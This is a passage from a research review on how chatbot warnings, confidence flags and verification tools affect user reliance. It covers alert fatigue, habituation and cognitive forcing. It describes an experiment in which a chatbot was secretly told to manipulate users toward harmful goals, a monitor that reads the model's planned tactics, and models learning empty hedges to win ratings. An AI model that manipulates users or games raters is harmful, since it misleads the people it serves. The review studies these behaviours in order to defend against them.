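Another group saw the answer as a diagram of claims and supporting arguments, each with its own confidence score. They opened the AI's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores. None of the three displays tested, including a single score for the whole answer, significantly improved accuracy. The scores came from GPT-4o mini, and the researchers chose not to select answers with accurate scores, so better estimates might have helped more.

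A description of where an AI tends to fail does not depend on the model's confidence. If the developer knows the pattern, the description could alert people even to mistakes the model makes with complete confidence. Cabrera, Perer and Hong's descriptions improved error detection in all three areas they tested. In the previous section's invented figures, fare rules accounted for 20 of the 50 wrong answers but only 80 of the 950 right ones. A notice telling users to doubt answers about fare rules would single out 40% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones, about as good as the realistic flag with few false alarms. Using the notice and the flag together would work better than either alone, as long as they did not mostly catch the same errors.

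Such descriptions need regular testing, because a new model may fail on different questions. Users also have to recognise that the description fits their question. Blanchard and colleagues note that none of the studies they reviewed varied the subject of the questions within one experiment, so it is unclear whether people examine answers more closely on subjects they know to be error-prone.

### Flagging manipulation

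Software can also flag attempts to influence the user. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that does this. The 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer participants towards a harmful goal, such as taking large risks with their money.

About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, which interrupted the chat after the chatbot's third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under any reply that used a manipulative tactic, labeling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary showed how often the chatbot had used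 such tactics.

Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true a relevant statement was. Those with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, while those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, a difference of half a standard deviation. People who used DISARM also thought the chatbot less ethical and its advice more biased, and were less inclined to act on it.

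This is a much clearer effect than Ibrahim and colleagues found for their fixed banners about flattery, but the tags may not have caused it. DISARM combined the tags with a compulsory notice, a tutorial, explanations and a summary, and no group saw the notice alone. Some participants may also have reported a smaller change because they had just learned that the chatbot was manipulative. Everyone talked to a manipulative chatbot, so an interface that made people reject all advice would have looked just as successful. A better test would include an honest chatbot, with occasional false flags, and a group that saw only a general notice.

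The flags were also more accurate than they could be in ordinary use. The researchers made the chatbot choose its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM took its flags from that plan. When they tried to identify tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels barely agreed with two human annotators' labels (κ of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The humans agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49). A company might be able to monitor its own model's plans this way, but someone running a deliberately manipulative chatbot would have no reason to reveal its plans.

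### Trusting the answers without a flag

The main danger of flagging some answers is that people may assume the rest are safe. With the realistic flag that raised few false alarms, 28 of the 50 wrong answers had no flag. A user who assumed that someone had checked the unflagged answers would act on all 28. She would be right to trust unflagged answers a little more, since 3% of them are wrong compared with 5% of all answers, but not to treat them as certain.

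Kim and colleagues' results are the closest thing to a test of whether hedging some answers makes people trust the others too much. If it did, people who saw hedges should have done worse on the unhedged wrong answers than people whose AI never hedged. They did no worse, giving the correct answer 44% of the time in the first-person group and 33% in the impersonal group, compared with 33% for people who saw no hedges. The first-person hedges may even have made people more careful with the unhedged answers.

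This is only mildly reassuring, because the comparison was exploratory and people saw just eight answers, half of them hedged. Someone who sees a hedge once in twenty answers, and finds over several months that the other answers are nearly always right, has more reason to stop checking the unhedged ones. A longer experiment should include wrong answers without hedges and report separately how often people accept them.

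A company can also tell users how reliable unflagged answers are, for instance that about 3 in 100 are still wrong. It can set a lower threshold for flagging where errors could do serious harm, as with a child's medicine. For the most serious decisions, it should advise users to check the answer whether or not it is flagged.

### Hedging for show

A hedge is informative only if it appears more often on doubtful answers. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward wording that raters like even when it doesn't match the model's confidence. *What large language models know and what people think they know* suggests that people's preference for detailed explanations may be one reason that models sound surer than their internal confidence warrants. If raters liked modest answers, a model could instead learn to add "I'm not sure, but" wherever it raised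 ratings.

Of the 186 people who saw hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 102 thought the AI could not settle the question, which is the interpretation a designer would want. A few suspected instead that the hedges were there to make the AI seem thoughtful or to avoid liability. Kim and colleagues warn that someone could add hedges to misinformation to make it more persuasive.

A developer can discourage empty hedges by training or testing a model with the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If its stated confidence is 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The expected score rises to 0.27 at a stated confidence of 95% and to 0.25 at 50%, so overconfidence and underconfidence both worsen it. A developer could also have separate software add the hedge, based on token probabilities or repeated samples, so that the wording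 doesn't come from the model.

Scoring requires questions with known answers. Yona and colleagues propose a standard called faithful uncertainty, which does not. Under this standard, the confidence a model expresses should match how consistently it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. A developer could test this even on personal questions, such as whether the user was unfair to a friend. But a sycophantic chatbot that took the user's side every time would pass without hedging, because its answers would be consistent.

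## What repetition does to warnings

Even an accurate warning is useful only if people keep responding to it. The traveller may read the line under her first answer with some care. But if she asks the chatbot 20 questions a day, she will have seen "ChatGPT can make mistakes" about 600 times after a month.

People often use "alert fatigue" to describe any decline in response to repeated warnings, but the decline can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, and it can happen even if every warning is justified. False-alarm learning happens when people notice a warning but have found that it is usually wrong. Overload happens when people receive more warnings than they have time to think about.

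| Cause | Why the user stops responding | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | She has seen the warning so often that she hardly notices it | Change how it looks, or show it less often |
| False-alarm learning | She has found that the answers it marks are usually right | Warn only when an error is more likely |
| Overload | She gets more warnings than she can consider | Reduce the total number, or combine them |

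### Three weeks of security warnings

The best evidence on habituation comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied habituation first in a brain scanner and then on people's own phones.

In the first experiment, 15 young adults lay in the scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each. Twenty always looked the same, and the other 20 changed form, with a symbol, a red background, a wobble or a zoom. They also saw ordinary software screens, some of them new each day, so the researchers could separate habituation from tiredness.

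Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as the warnings recurred. An eye tracker recorded an average of 9.1 fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in part of an image, on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

The second experiment was more realistic, since nobody ordinarily sees hundreds of warnings and screens in half an hour. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three Android apps from an app store that the researchers had built but presented as somebody else's. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions that the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they were supposed to refuse, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. They saw about five warnings a day, and a little over a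 third included one of these four permissions.

| Warning's appearance | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changed each time | 87% | 76% |

In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning reduced the odds of refusing a risky app by 2.7% if the warnings looked the same and by 1.2% if they changed. The effect of one warning is small, but the average student saw 71. A day or more without warnings roughly doubled the odds of refusal, though this estimate was imprecise.

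Warnings in both groups were equally frequent and reliable, so the 21-point difference at the end is good evidence that habituation caused much of the decline. Refusals still fell by 11 points in the group that saw changing warnings. Some students may have learned that installing apps that seemed risky did no harm, since the researchers had made sure all the apps were safe.

The refusal rates cover only risky apps. If the changing warnings also led students to refuse safe apps more often, part of the warnings' advantage came from general caution rather than from students being better at telling risky apps from safe ones.

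### Habituation to a warning nobody has seen before

People can also ignore a warning the first time they see it because they have repeatedly dismissed other messages. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 people sort pictures of Batman into photographs and animations. After each picture, participants had to dismiss a box reporting their score. They saw a single security warning, either after the first picture or after the fifteenth, by which time they had dismissed 14 boxes.

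People who had dismissed the boxes paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to choose the safer option. This effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the boxes. The researchers showed some people a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning to test whether tiredness explained the result, and concluded that it did not. A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study of this carry-over. Designers could reduce it by making warnings look different from routine notifications or require a different action.

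This matters for a company that adds answer-specific warnings to a chatbot that already has a general notice. If the warning on the traveller's doubtful answer is another line of small type in the same place, she may ignore it the first time it appears. The general notice would then do harm, because she would have learned from it to overlook the more useful warning.

### Alert fatigue in hospitals

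Doctors dismiss most of the alerts that hospital software gives them about drug interactions, allergies and overdue care. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to find out why. They analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians had received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,203 drug alerts.

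The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, which are reminders the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. These reductions are relative, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

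If habituation caused the fatigue, acceptance of a new reminder should start high and then fall. Six reminders were new enough to test this, and only one, for flu vaccination in older patients, showed this pattern. Ancker and colleagues think this happened because patients who came in later in the season had often been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the rest showed no clear trend. The researchers conclude that complex work and uninformative alerts cause the fatigue.

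The evidence against habituation is weaker than it looks. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may already have habituated to any new reminder that looked like the old ones, as the Batman experiment suggests. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy exposure could have hidden an effect.

The evidence for overload is also limited. The 30% figure compares clinicians who received different numbers of reminders, and their patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which simple overload would not predict. Better evidence comes from a randomised trial of public health messages by Baseman and colleagues, cited by Ancker and colleagues. Each additional message per week reduced the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

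Ignoring a repeated reminder may also be reasonable. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once dismissed later repeats for that patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted the first one. A doctor who has already decided that a patient does not need a test learns nothing from a second reminder. The remedy in such cases is to have the software record the decision.

### An alert that did lose its effect

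Doctors' response to one hospital alert did decline steadily. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) followed an alert that asked doctors to consider recruiting a patient for a clinical trial. Ancker and colleagues report that the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The study covered 907 alerts and 178 physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*.

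Ancker and colleagues report a decline of 2.7% per week, while Fierce Healthcare reports 2.7% every two weeks. The slower rate fits better, because it would reduce a 50% response rate to about 31% in 36 weeks, while the faster rate would reduce it to 19%.

This looks like habituation, but the average physician received only about five of these alerts in eight months. Some physicians may have learned that few of their patients were suitable or willing. Others may have habituated to hospital alerts in general. Researchers would have to vary the alert's appearance and accuracy independently to separate these explanations.

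Overload is easier to see in a more recent trial, *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, in which alerts invited clinicians to enrol heart-failure patients. On a day when clinicians saw one of these alerts, they also saw a median of 28 unrelated ones. The system produced 1,191 enrolment alerts, and clinicians enrolled 23 of the 145 eligible patients. Most of the repeats seem to have achieved very little. Before the researchers changed the protocol, the median patient had generated 12 alerts, but at least half of the enrolled patients joined after no more than two.

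### What a high override rate means

An override is a decision to go ahead despite an alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescription alerts and found average override rates from 46% to 96%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92% of drug-interaction alerts in 2020 (6,551 of 7,098).

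These figures do not show that doctors ignored 92% of useful warnings. In the studies in Poly and colleagues' review that assessed the overrides, researchers judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. A doctor can also override a warning and still follow its advice. In 60% of the overrides at the Saudi hospital, the doctor's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose "as recommended". Some doctors may have meant this, while others may have picked whichever reason was quickest to click.

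Override rates also depend on how often the software repeats a warning. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes a reminder that appeared 1.12 times per patient before a redesign and 4.92 times after it. Staff clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, so the response rate fell from about 60 clicks per 100 appearances to 14.

Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. But the pharmacists may have treated the remaining alerts exactly as before. If they had nearly always overridden the retired alerts, removing those would have lowered the average by itself. A chatbot company should therefore judge its warnings by how many errors users catch, instead of how many warnings they dismiss.

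### Permission prompts from AI agents

The closest evidence from AI is about permission prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. These prompts differ from a notice about wrong answers, but they also rely on the user to watch for an AI's mistakes, and they appear often.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

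The low overall rate is stronger evidence than the decline. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, so repetition may not explain the whole difference unless the researchers placed the dangerous command at random. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most of the prompts with automated checks, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly.

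In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This suggests that they still read some of what the agent shows them. They can have opinions about a plan, whereas most prompts concern routine commands that they are right to approve.

Some prompts are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine but could do anything. In 80 of the 290 reports the paper analyses, users had switched off approval altogether, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and growing less careful over time, and some skipped the review when they were in a hurry.

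Users who approve fewer actions by hand are not necessarily supervising less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching for signs of trouble instead of reading every prompt.

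### Would a changing notice help?

If a company varied the colour or position of its notice, as Vance and colleagues' results might suggest, the change would reduce habituation and the traveller would probably notice the notice more often, but it would be no more informative. The app warnings in their study listed what each app would do, so a student who looked at one could see whether the app was risky. A general notice has no such details.

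Changing the notice's appearance might even speed up false-alarm learning. Someone who has stopped seeing the notice has no opinion of it, but someone who keeps seeing it will repeatedly find that the answer above it was right. Changing the appearance makes more sense for a flag that appears mainly on doubtful answers, because noticing that flag is useful. There are also gaps between its appearances, and the phone experiment suggests that time without warnings helps people's attention recover.

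### When a warning is worth showing

A company needs a rule for deciding which answers deserve a warning. If the warning asks the user to check an answer, it is worth showing when:

chance of error × loss from acting on the error × chance that checking catches it > cost of checking

The left side is the average loss that a check would prevent. The lowest chance of error that justifies a warning is the cost divided by the product of the loss and the chance of catching the error. The table applies this formula to four questions, using invented figures.

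| Question | Loss if wrong | Chance a check catches it | Cost of checking | Warn if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I change my flight free of charge? | $100 | 80% | $5 | 6.3% |
| When does the café open? | $10 | 95% | $1 | 10.5% |
| How much medicine can my child take? | $10,000 | 95% | $5 | 0.05% |
| Was I unfair to my friend? | $200 | 2% | $5 | Never |

If 5% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, checking an answer about a flight would save $4 on average and cost $5, so a notice under every such answer is not worth it. Checking a flagged answer with a 30% chance of error would save about $24. The medicine question is worth a warning even if the chatbot is wrong only once in a thousand times. Telling someone to check the answer about her friend is not worthwhile at any error rate, because the check would almost never settle the matter.

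The rule applies to each warning separately, but warnings also affect how people respond to later ones. Ancker and colleagues describe a tendency called probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it proves to be right. Suppose 1,000 answers all have the same stakes as the flight question, and the earlier flag marks 135 of them, with 40 hits and 95 false alarms. A user who matches probabilities will check about 30% of the flagged answers. Now suppose the company, to protect itself from lawsuits, puts the same flag on the other 865 answers, 10 of which are wrong. Only 5% of flagged answers are now wrong, so she will check about 5% of them.

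| Answers with a flag | Answers she checks | Errors caught in the original 135 | Errors caught in the other 865 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 doubtful ones | 40 | 9.5 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

She makes more checks but catches about a fifth as many errors. The extra flags help her catch less than half an error in total, but they lead her to miss eight she would otherwise have caught. If one of those eight had concerned the dose of a child's medicine, missing it could have done far more harm than the extra flags prevented.

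Real people may not respond this strongly to false alarms. Weather forecasters call the problem the cry wolf effect, and they disagree about how large it is. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a paper on flood warnings, cites research that supports the effect and research that calls it a myth. In one experiment, false alarms had little effect, and the researchers found no evidence that reducing them would significantly increase compliance. But the paper adds that the warning thresholds weather services use make sense only if forecasters take the effect into account.

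Even a small drop in how often the user checks flagged answers can matter. If she always checked them, the original 135 flags would prevent $3,200 of losses for $675 of checking, a gain of $2,525. Extra flags that just pass the rule and are worth $100 in total would do more harm than good if they made her ignore more than 4% of the original flags. The company should therefore set its threshold somewhat higher than the rule sets it, and test how much less often people check flagged answers when there are more flags.

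*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019), which models evacuation orders as a game between an authority and the public, concludes that the best remedy is to detect threats better. For a chatbot, this means a flag that separates right answers from wrong ones more accurately. Surprisingly, making an order more costly for the authority to give can also restore people's willingness to obey it in the model. A chatbot company pays almost nothing to add another warning, but it could create a similar deterrent by penalising needless warnings when it trains or tests the chatbot.

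High-stakes subjects remain difficult because the rule requires a warning on every answer about medicine doses, even though nearly all of those answers may be right. The company could at least make these warnings look different and require a different action, so that people used to dismissing flags about cafés do not dismiss these by habit.

### Nobody has tested whether AI warnings last

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same AI notice over several sessions and measured whether they kept heeding it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested banners that stayed on screen for one eight-turn conversation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) compared warnings given before a chat with warnings triggered by manipulative replies, and people's compliance with the AI's steering differed between its five groups. But the study took each participant 30 to 40 minutes.

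Todkar claims that people habituate to AI disclaimers. The evidence is that a banner above paragraphs about AI received an average influence rating of 3.11 out of 5, compared with 3.12 for paragraphs with no disclaimer. This difference of 0.01 comes from a single survey, so it can't show whether people's responses to disclaimers change over time.

Longer experiments are possible, because researchers have already run them on other features of chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial by OpenAI and MIT, varied whether people spoke or typed and what they talked about. *Tailored to you* (2026) varied whether a chatbot remembered earlier sessions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 1,996 people rated conversations over a month. They were at first drawn to a chatbot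 that tried to build a relationship with them, but its appeal declined with continued use, which an experiment limited to the first conversation would not have shown.

Some evidence supports relying on short studies. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, concluded from the brain-scanner experiment that habituation within one session is a valid guide to habituation over a week. But this applies to studies that repeat a warning many times and measure the decline in response, whereas most AI experiments have measured only whether a warning works while it is new.

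The effect of a general notice in a short experiment is probably the most a company can hope for, because users will get used to the notice and find it uninformative. An accurate flag might instead gain influence as people find that the answers it marks are often wrong. The evidence does not show that either kind of warning produces lasting caution.

A month-long trial could test this by giving people a chatbot with a general notice, an accurate flag or no warning, and adding a few known errors to its answers each week. The researchers would record how often people accepted right and wrong answers. In the last week, they could change the warning's appearance for half of the participants in each warning group. If those people began catching errors again, habituation was probably the cause. If they noticed the new design but checked no more answers than before, they had probably learned that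 the warning was not worth their time.

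## Giving users a check they can carry out

A person can notice a warning, believe it and still follow the wrong answer. Once the traveller doubts the chatbot, the warning helps her only if she checks the answer, finds the mistake and changes her plans.

### How much is lost between doubt and action

Suppose 100 people get a wrong answer and all of them read a warning and take it seriously. Half of them check the answer, 60% of the checks reveal the mistake, and 80% of the people who discover it change their decision. These rates are invented, but none is especially pessimistic. The share who avoid the mistake is:

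0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24

If 50 out of 100 people check a wrong answer, 30 find the mistake and 24 act on what they found, the other 76 still follow the wrong answer. Even if each of the three steps worked 80% of the time, nearly half would follow it.

If a more alarming warning raised the share of people who check from 50% to 75%, it would protect 36 people instead of 24. An easier check that revealed 90% of the mistakes would also protect 36, without frightening anyone. Doing both would protect 54.

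People don't always follow through on their doubts about an answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which Liu and colleagues recorded what 77 people did while a chatbot gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on the chatbot most had a habit of hesitating over a false statement and then accepting it anyway. Blanchard and colleagues also suggest that links to sources make people more likely to attempt a check, while descriptions of where an AI tends to fail make the check more likely to succeed.

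### A button that does the checking

The easiest check is one that software carries out for the user. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. Each person sent one question from a list to either a highly conversational chatbot or a less conversational one, and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

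The researchers also varied what came with the answer. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, a third could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had no way to check. Everyone then rated the chatbot's credibility.

People found the more conversational chatbot more credible, even when its claims were absurd. The icon alone was not enough to counter this, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a report from Sundar's university. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. When clicking was optional, nearly half clicked.

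People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, which could explain some of the difference. The required button avoids this problem because everyone had to click it. But every answer in the experiment was false, so it cannot show whether the button would also have reassured people about true ones. Probably fewer than half would click in ordinary use, since these people had only one answer to consider and the button was in front of them.

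### Some people always check and others never do

Outside the laboratory, most chatbot users can open a search engine whenever they like. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 participants the same freedom. They answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen, and three of the chatbot's answers were correct. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a web search button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

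Most of the 199 people checked either every answer or none, with 82 visiting ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none. Whether they checked did not detectably depend on whether the chatbot's answer was right. The checkers therefore put as much effort into right answers as wrong ones, and an accurate flag could reduce the effort wasted on right ones.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as if it existed before the task, but they measured it afterward. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in a mistake would naturally report less trust, so the link could partly be due to checking lowering trust. People also looked elsewhere more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this finding has the same problem because participants rated the difficulty after answering.

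Visiting more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate, partly because the researchers had picked questions on which sources conflict. One asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot wrongly answered 2000, the year Estonia gave internet access a legal basis, and many websites give the same date. The researchers' answer was 2009, when France recognised the right. A participant who searched quickly could easily find a page that gave the same answer as the chatbot and stop there. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments on false news by Aslett and colleagues, in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

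People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this could be an efficient way to check. The researchers did not assign anyone to do it, though, so these people may have been better at the task anyway. A second chatbot may also repeat the first one's mistake if both rely on the same web pages.

Half of the participants had a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis but gave the same facts as the neutral one. Warmth did not change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with wrong answers (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result because the effect on right answers was not significant (p = 0.057). However, the two effects were almost the same size, so it is more likely that warmth made people readier to accept any answer. If a company adds a warning to a very friendly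 chatbot, the chatbot's tone may undo some of the warning's effect.

### Intending to check

In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues tested a set of safety cues on 200 Chinese adults aged 60 and over. Each person saw screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about a travel or service decision and one about poor sleep and tiredness. Half the participants also saw source labels and a short note warning that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them. The note recommended checking authoritative sources and consulting a professional where appropriate.

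| Outcome | Without cues | With cues | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to check (1 to 7) | 4.41 | 4.72 | Increase of 0.29 (0.13 to 0.46) |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1 to 7) | 5.03 | 4.97 | No reliable change |
| Trustworthiness of the answer and system (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 5.20 | Decrease of 0.20 (0.02 to 0.38) |
| Opened the source information | 27% | 42% | Odds ratio 1.76 (0.95 to 3.27) |

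The cues clearly increased people's stated intentions, but the evidence that they changed behavior is weaker. People who saw the cues were more likely to open the source information, but 30% of them had been to college, compared with 14% of the other group. After the researchers adjusted for education and other differences, chance could explain the difference in how many people opened it (p = 0.07).

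Opening the panel was also a very small step. It contained a brief neutral text, and the labels were generic, such as "authoritative source A", so nobody could have used them to check anything. Yu and colleagues describe the click as a sign of curiosity about sources, not real verification.

The researchers report that trust calibration improved. Their index is people's intention to rely minus their intention to check, and they treat a lower score as better, so anything that makes people more cautious counts as an improvement. The answers in the screenshots contained no mistakes, and people who saw the cues trusted those answers slightly less. Lower trust might be useful with a chatbot that makes mistakes, but this experiment could not show whether the cues would help anyone find one.

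### Sources, contradictions and explanations

A chatbot can support its answer with an explanation, links to sources, or both. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared these in an experiment with 308 people. Participants answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. The table shows how often they gave Theta's answer as their own.

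| Theta's answer came with | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

When people saw only an answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, which is what a warning should do.

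Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. But in five experiments with 731 people that *AI Watchdog* cites, explanations did reduce over-reliance, though only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone. The traveller can follow a worked calculation line by line, but has nothing to test in a fluent paragraph about fare rules.

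Whether companies should keep explanations depends on how often the chatbot is right and how harmful its mistakes are. Adding an explanation to an answer with sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 percentage points and of wrong ones by 8.7. If half of the answers are wrong, that does more harm than good. For a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the same changes would do more good than harm unless following a wrong answer was more than about 14 times as bad as rejecting a right one. The traveller would therefore benefit from the explanation, but a parent asking about a medicine dose might be better off without it.

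Some wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictions like this, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. This contradiction is easy to check because both figures are on the screen. However, only three wrong answers contained a contradiction, and no right answers did, so the result may partly reflect those three questions. Software that highlighted contradictions could help users, but most wrong answers probably won't contain any.

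Kim and colleagues also recorded whether people opened the sources. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, people opened at least one source 25% of the time. They then answered correctly in only 37% of cases, although the sources were generally accurate. So people both opened a source and answered correctly on just 9% of these questions. Some of those answers would have been right anyway, since people who had sources but did not open them were right 24% of the time.

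As in the experiment on web search, many people never checked. Of the 308 participants, 189 opened no sources, and 45 opened them every time they could. People spent about two minutes on answers for which they opened a source, twice as long as on the others.

Some participants treated the sources as a sign of quality without reading them. Several wrote that links made Theta more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no links. Judging answers by whether they have links works poorly if a chatbot attaches respectable-looking links to its mistakes. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues studied 1,417 Germans who saw AI answers about the 2024 European elections, and found that highly credible sources made people less likely to choose to verify an answer.

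Putting the evidence inside the chatbot may help users check its answers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Participants could reveal the documents behind the verdict with one click, without leaving the page. They used this evidence consistently and called it their most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used it less often when the AI also gave a written explanation. The five-minute limit per claim and the instruction to assess the AI probably made them more diligent than someone using a chatbot to change a flight.

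### Making people think first

Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, using measures called cognitive forcing functions. Researchers borrowed these from medicine, where a checklist or a pause can stop a doctor from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test in which 199 people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation at once. Others used one of three "forcing" designs, which made them decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or ask for it. The table gives the results for identifying the ingredient, with the three forcing designs combined.

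| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection helped people resist bad advice, recovering almost half of the accuracy they lost when the AI was wrong. But overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must also have resisted some good advice and done slightly worse when the AI was right. Based on the averages in the table, their accuracy on those meals was about 67% with forced reflection and 72% without it.

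People found the forcing designs more complicated than the simple ones. On average, they liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences could be due to chance. The people who liked and trusted a design most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user ratings could easily pick the wrong one. The wait, during which users see a message that the AI is working, would also add up to ten minutes a day for someone who asks 20 questions. The forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

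Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's influence, particularly on people with a low need for cognition.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on writing tasks. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. A second had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

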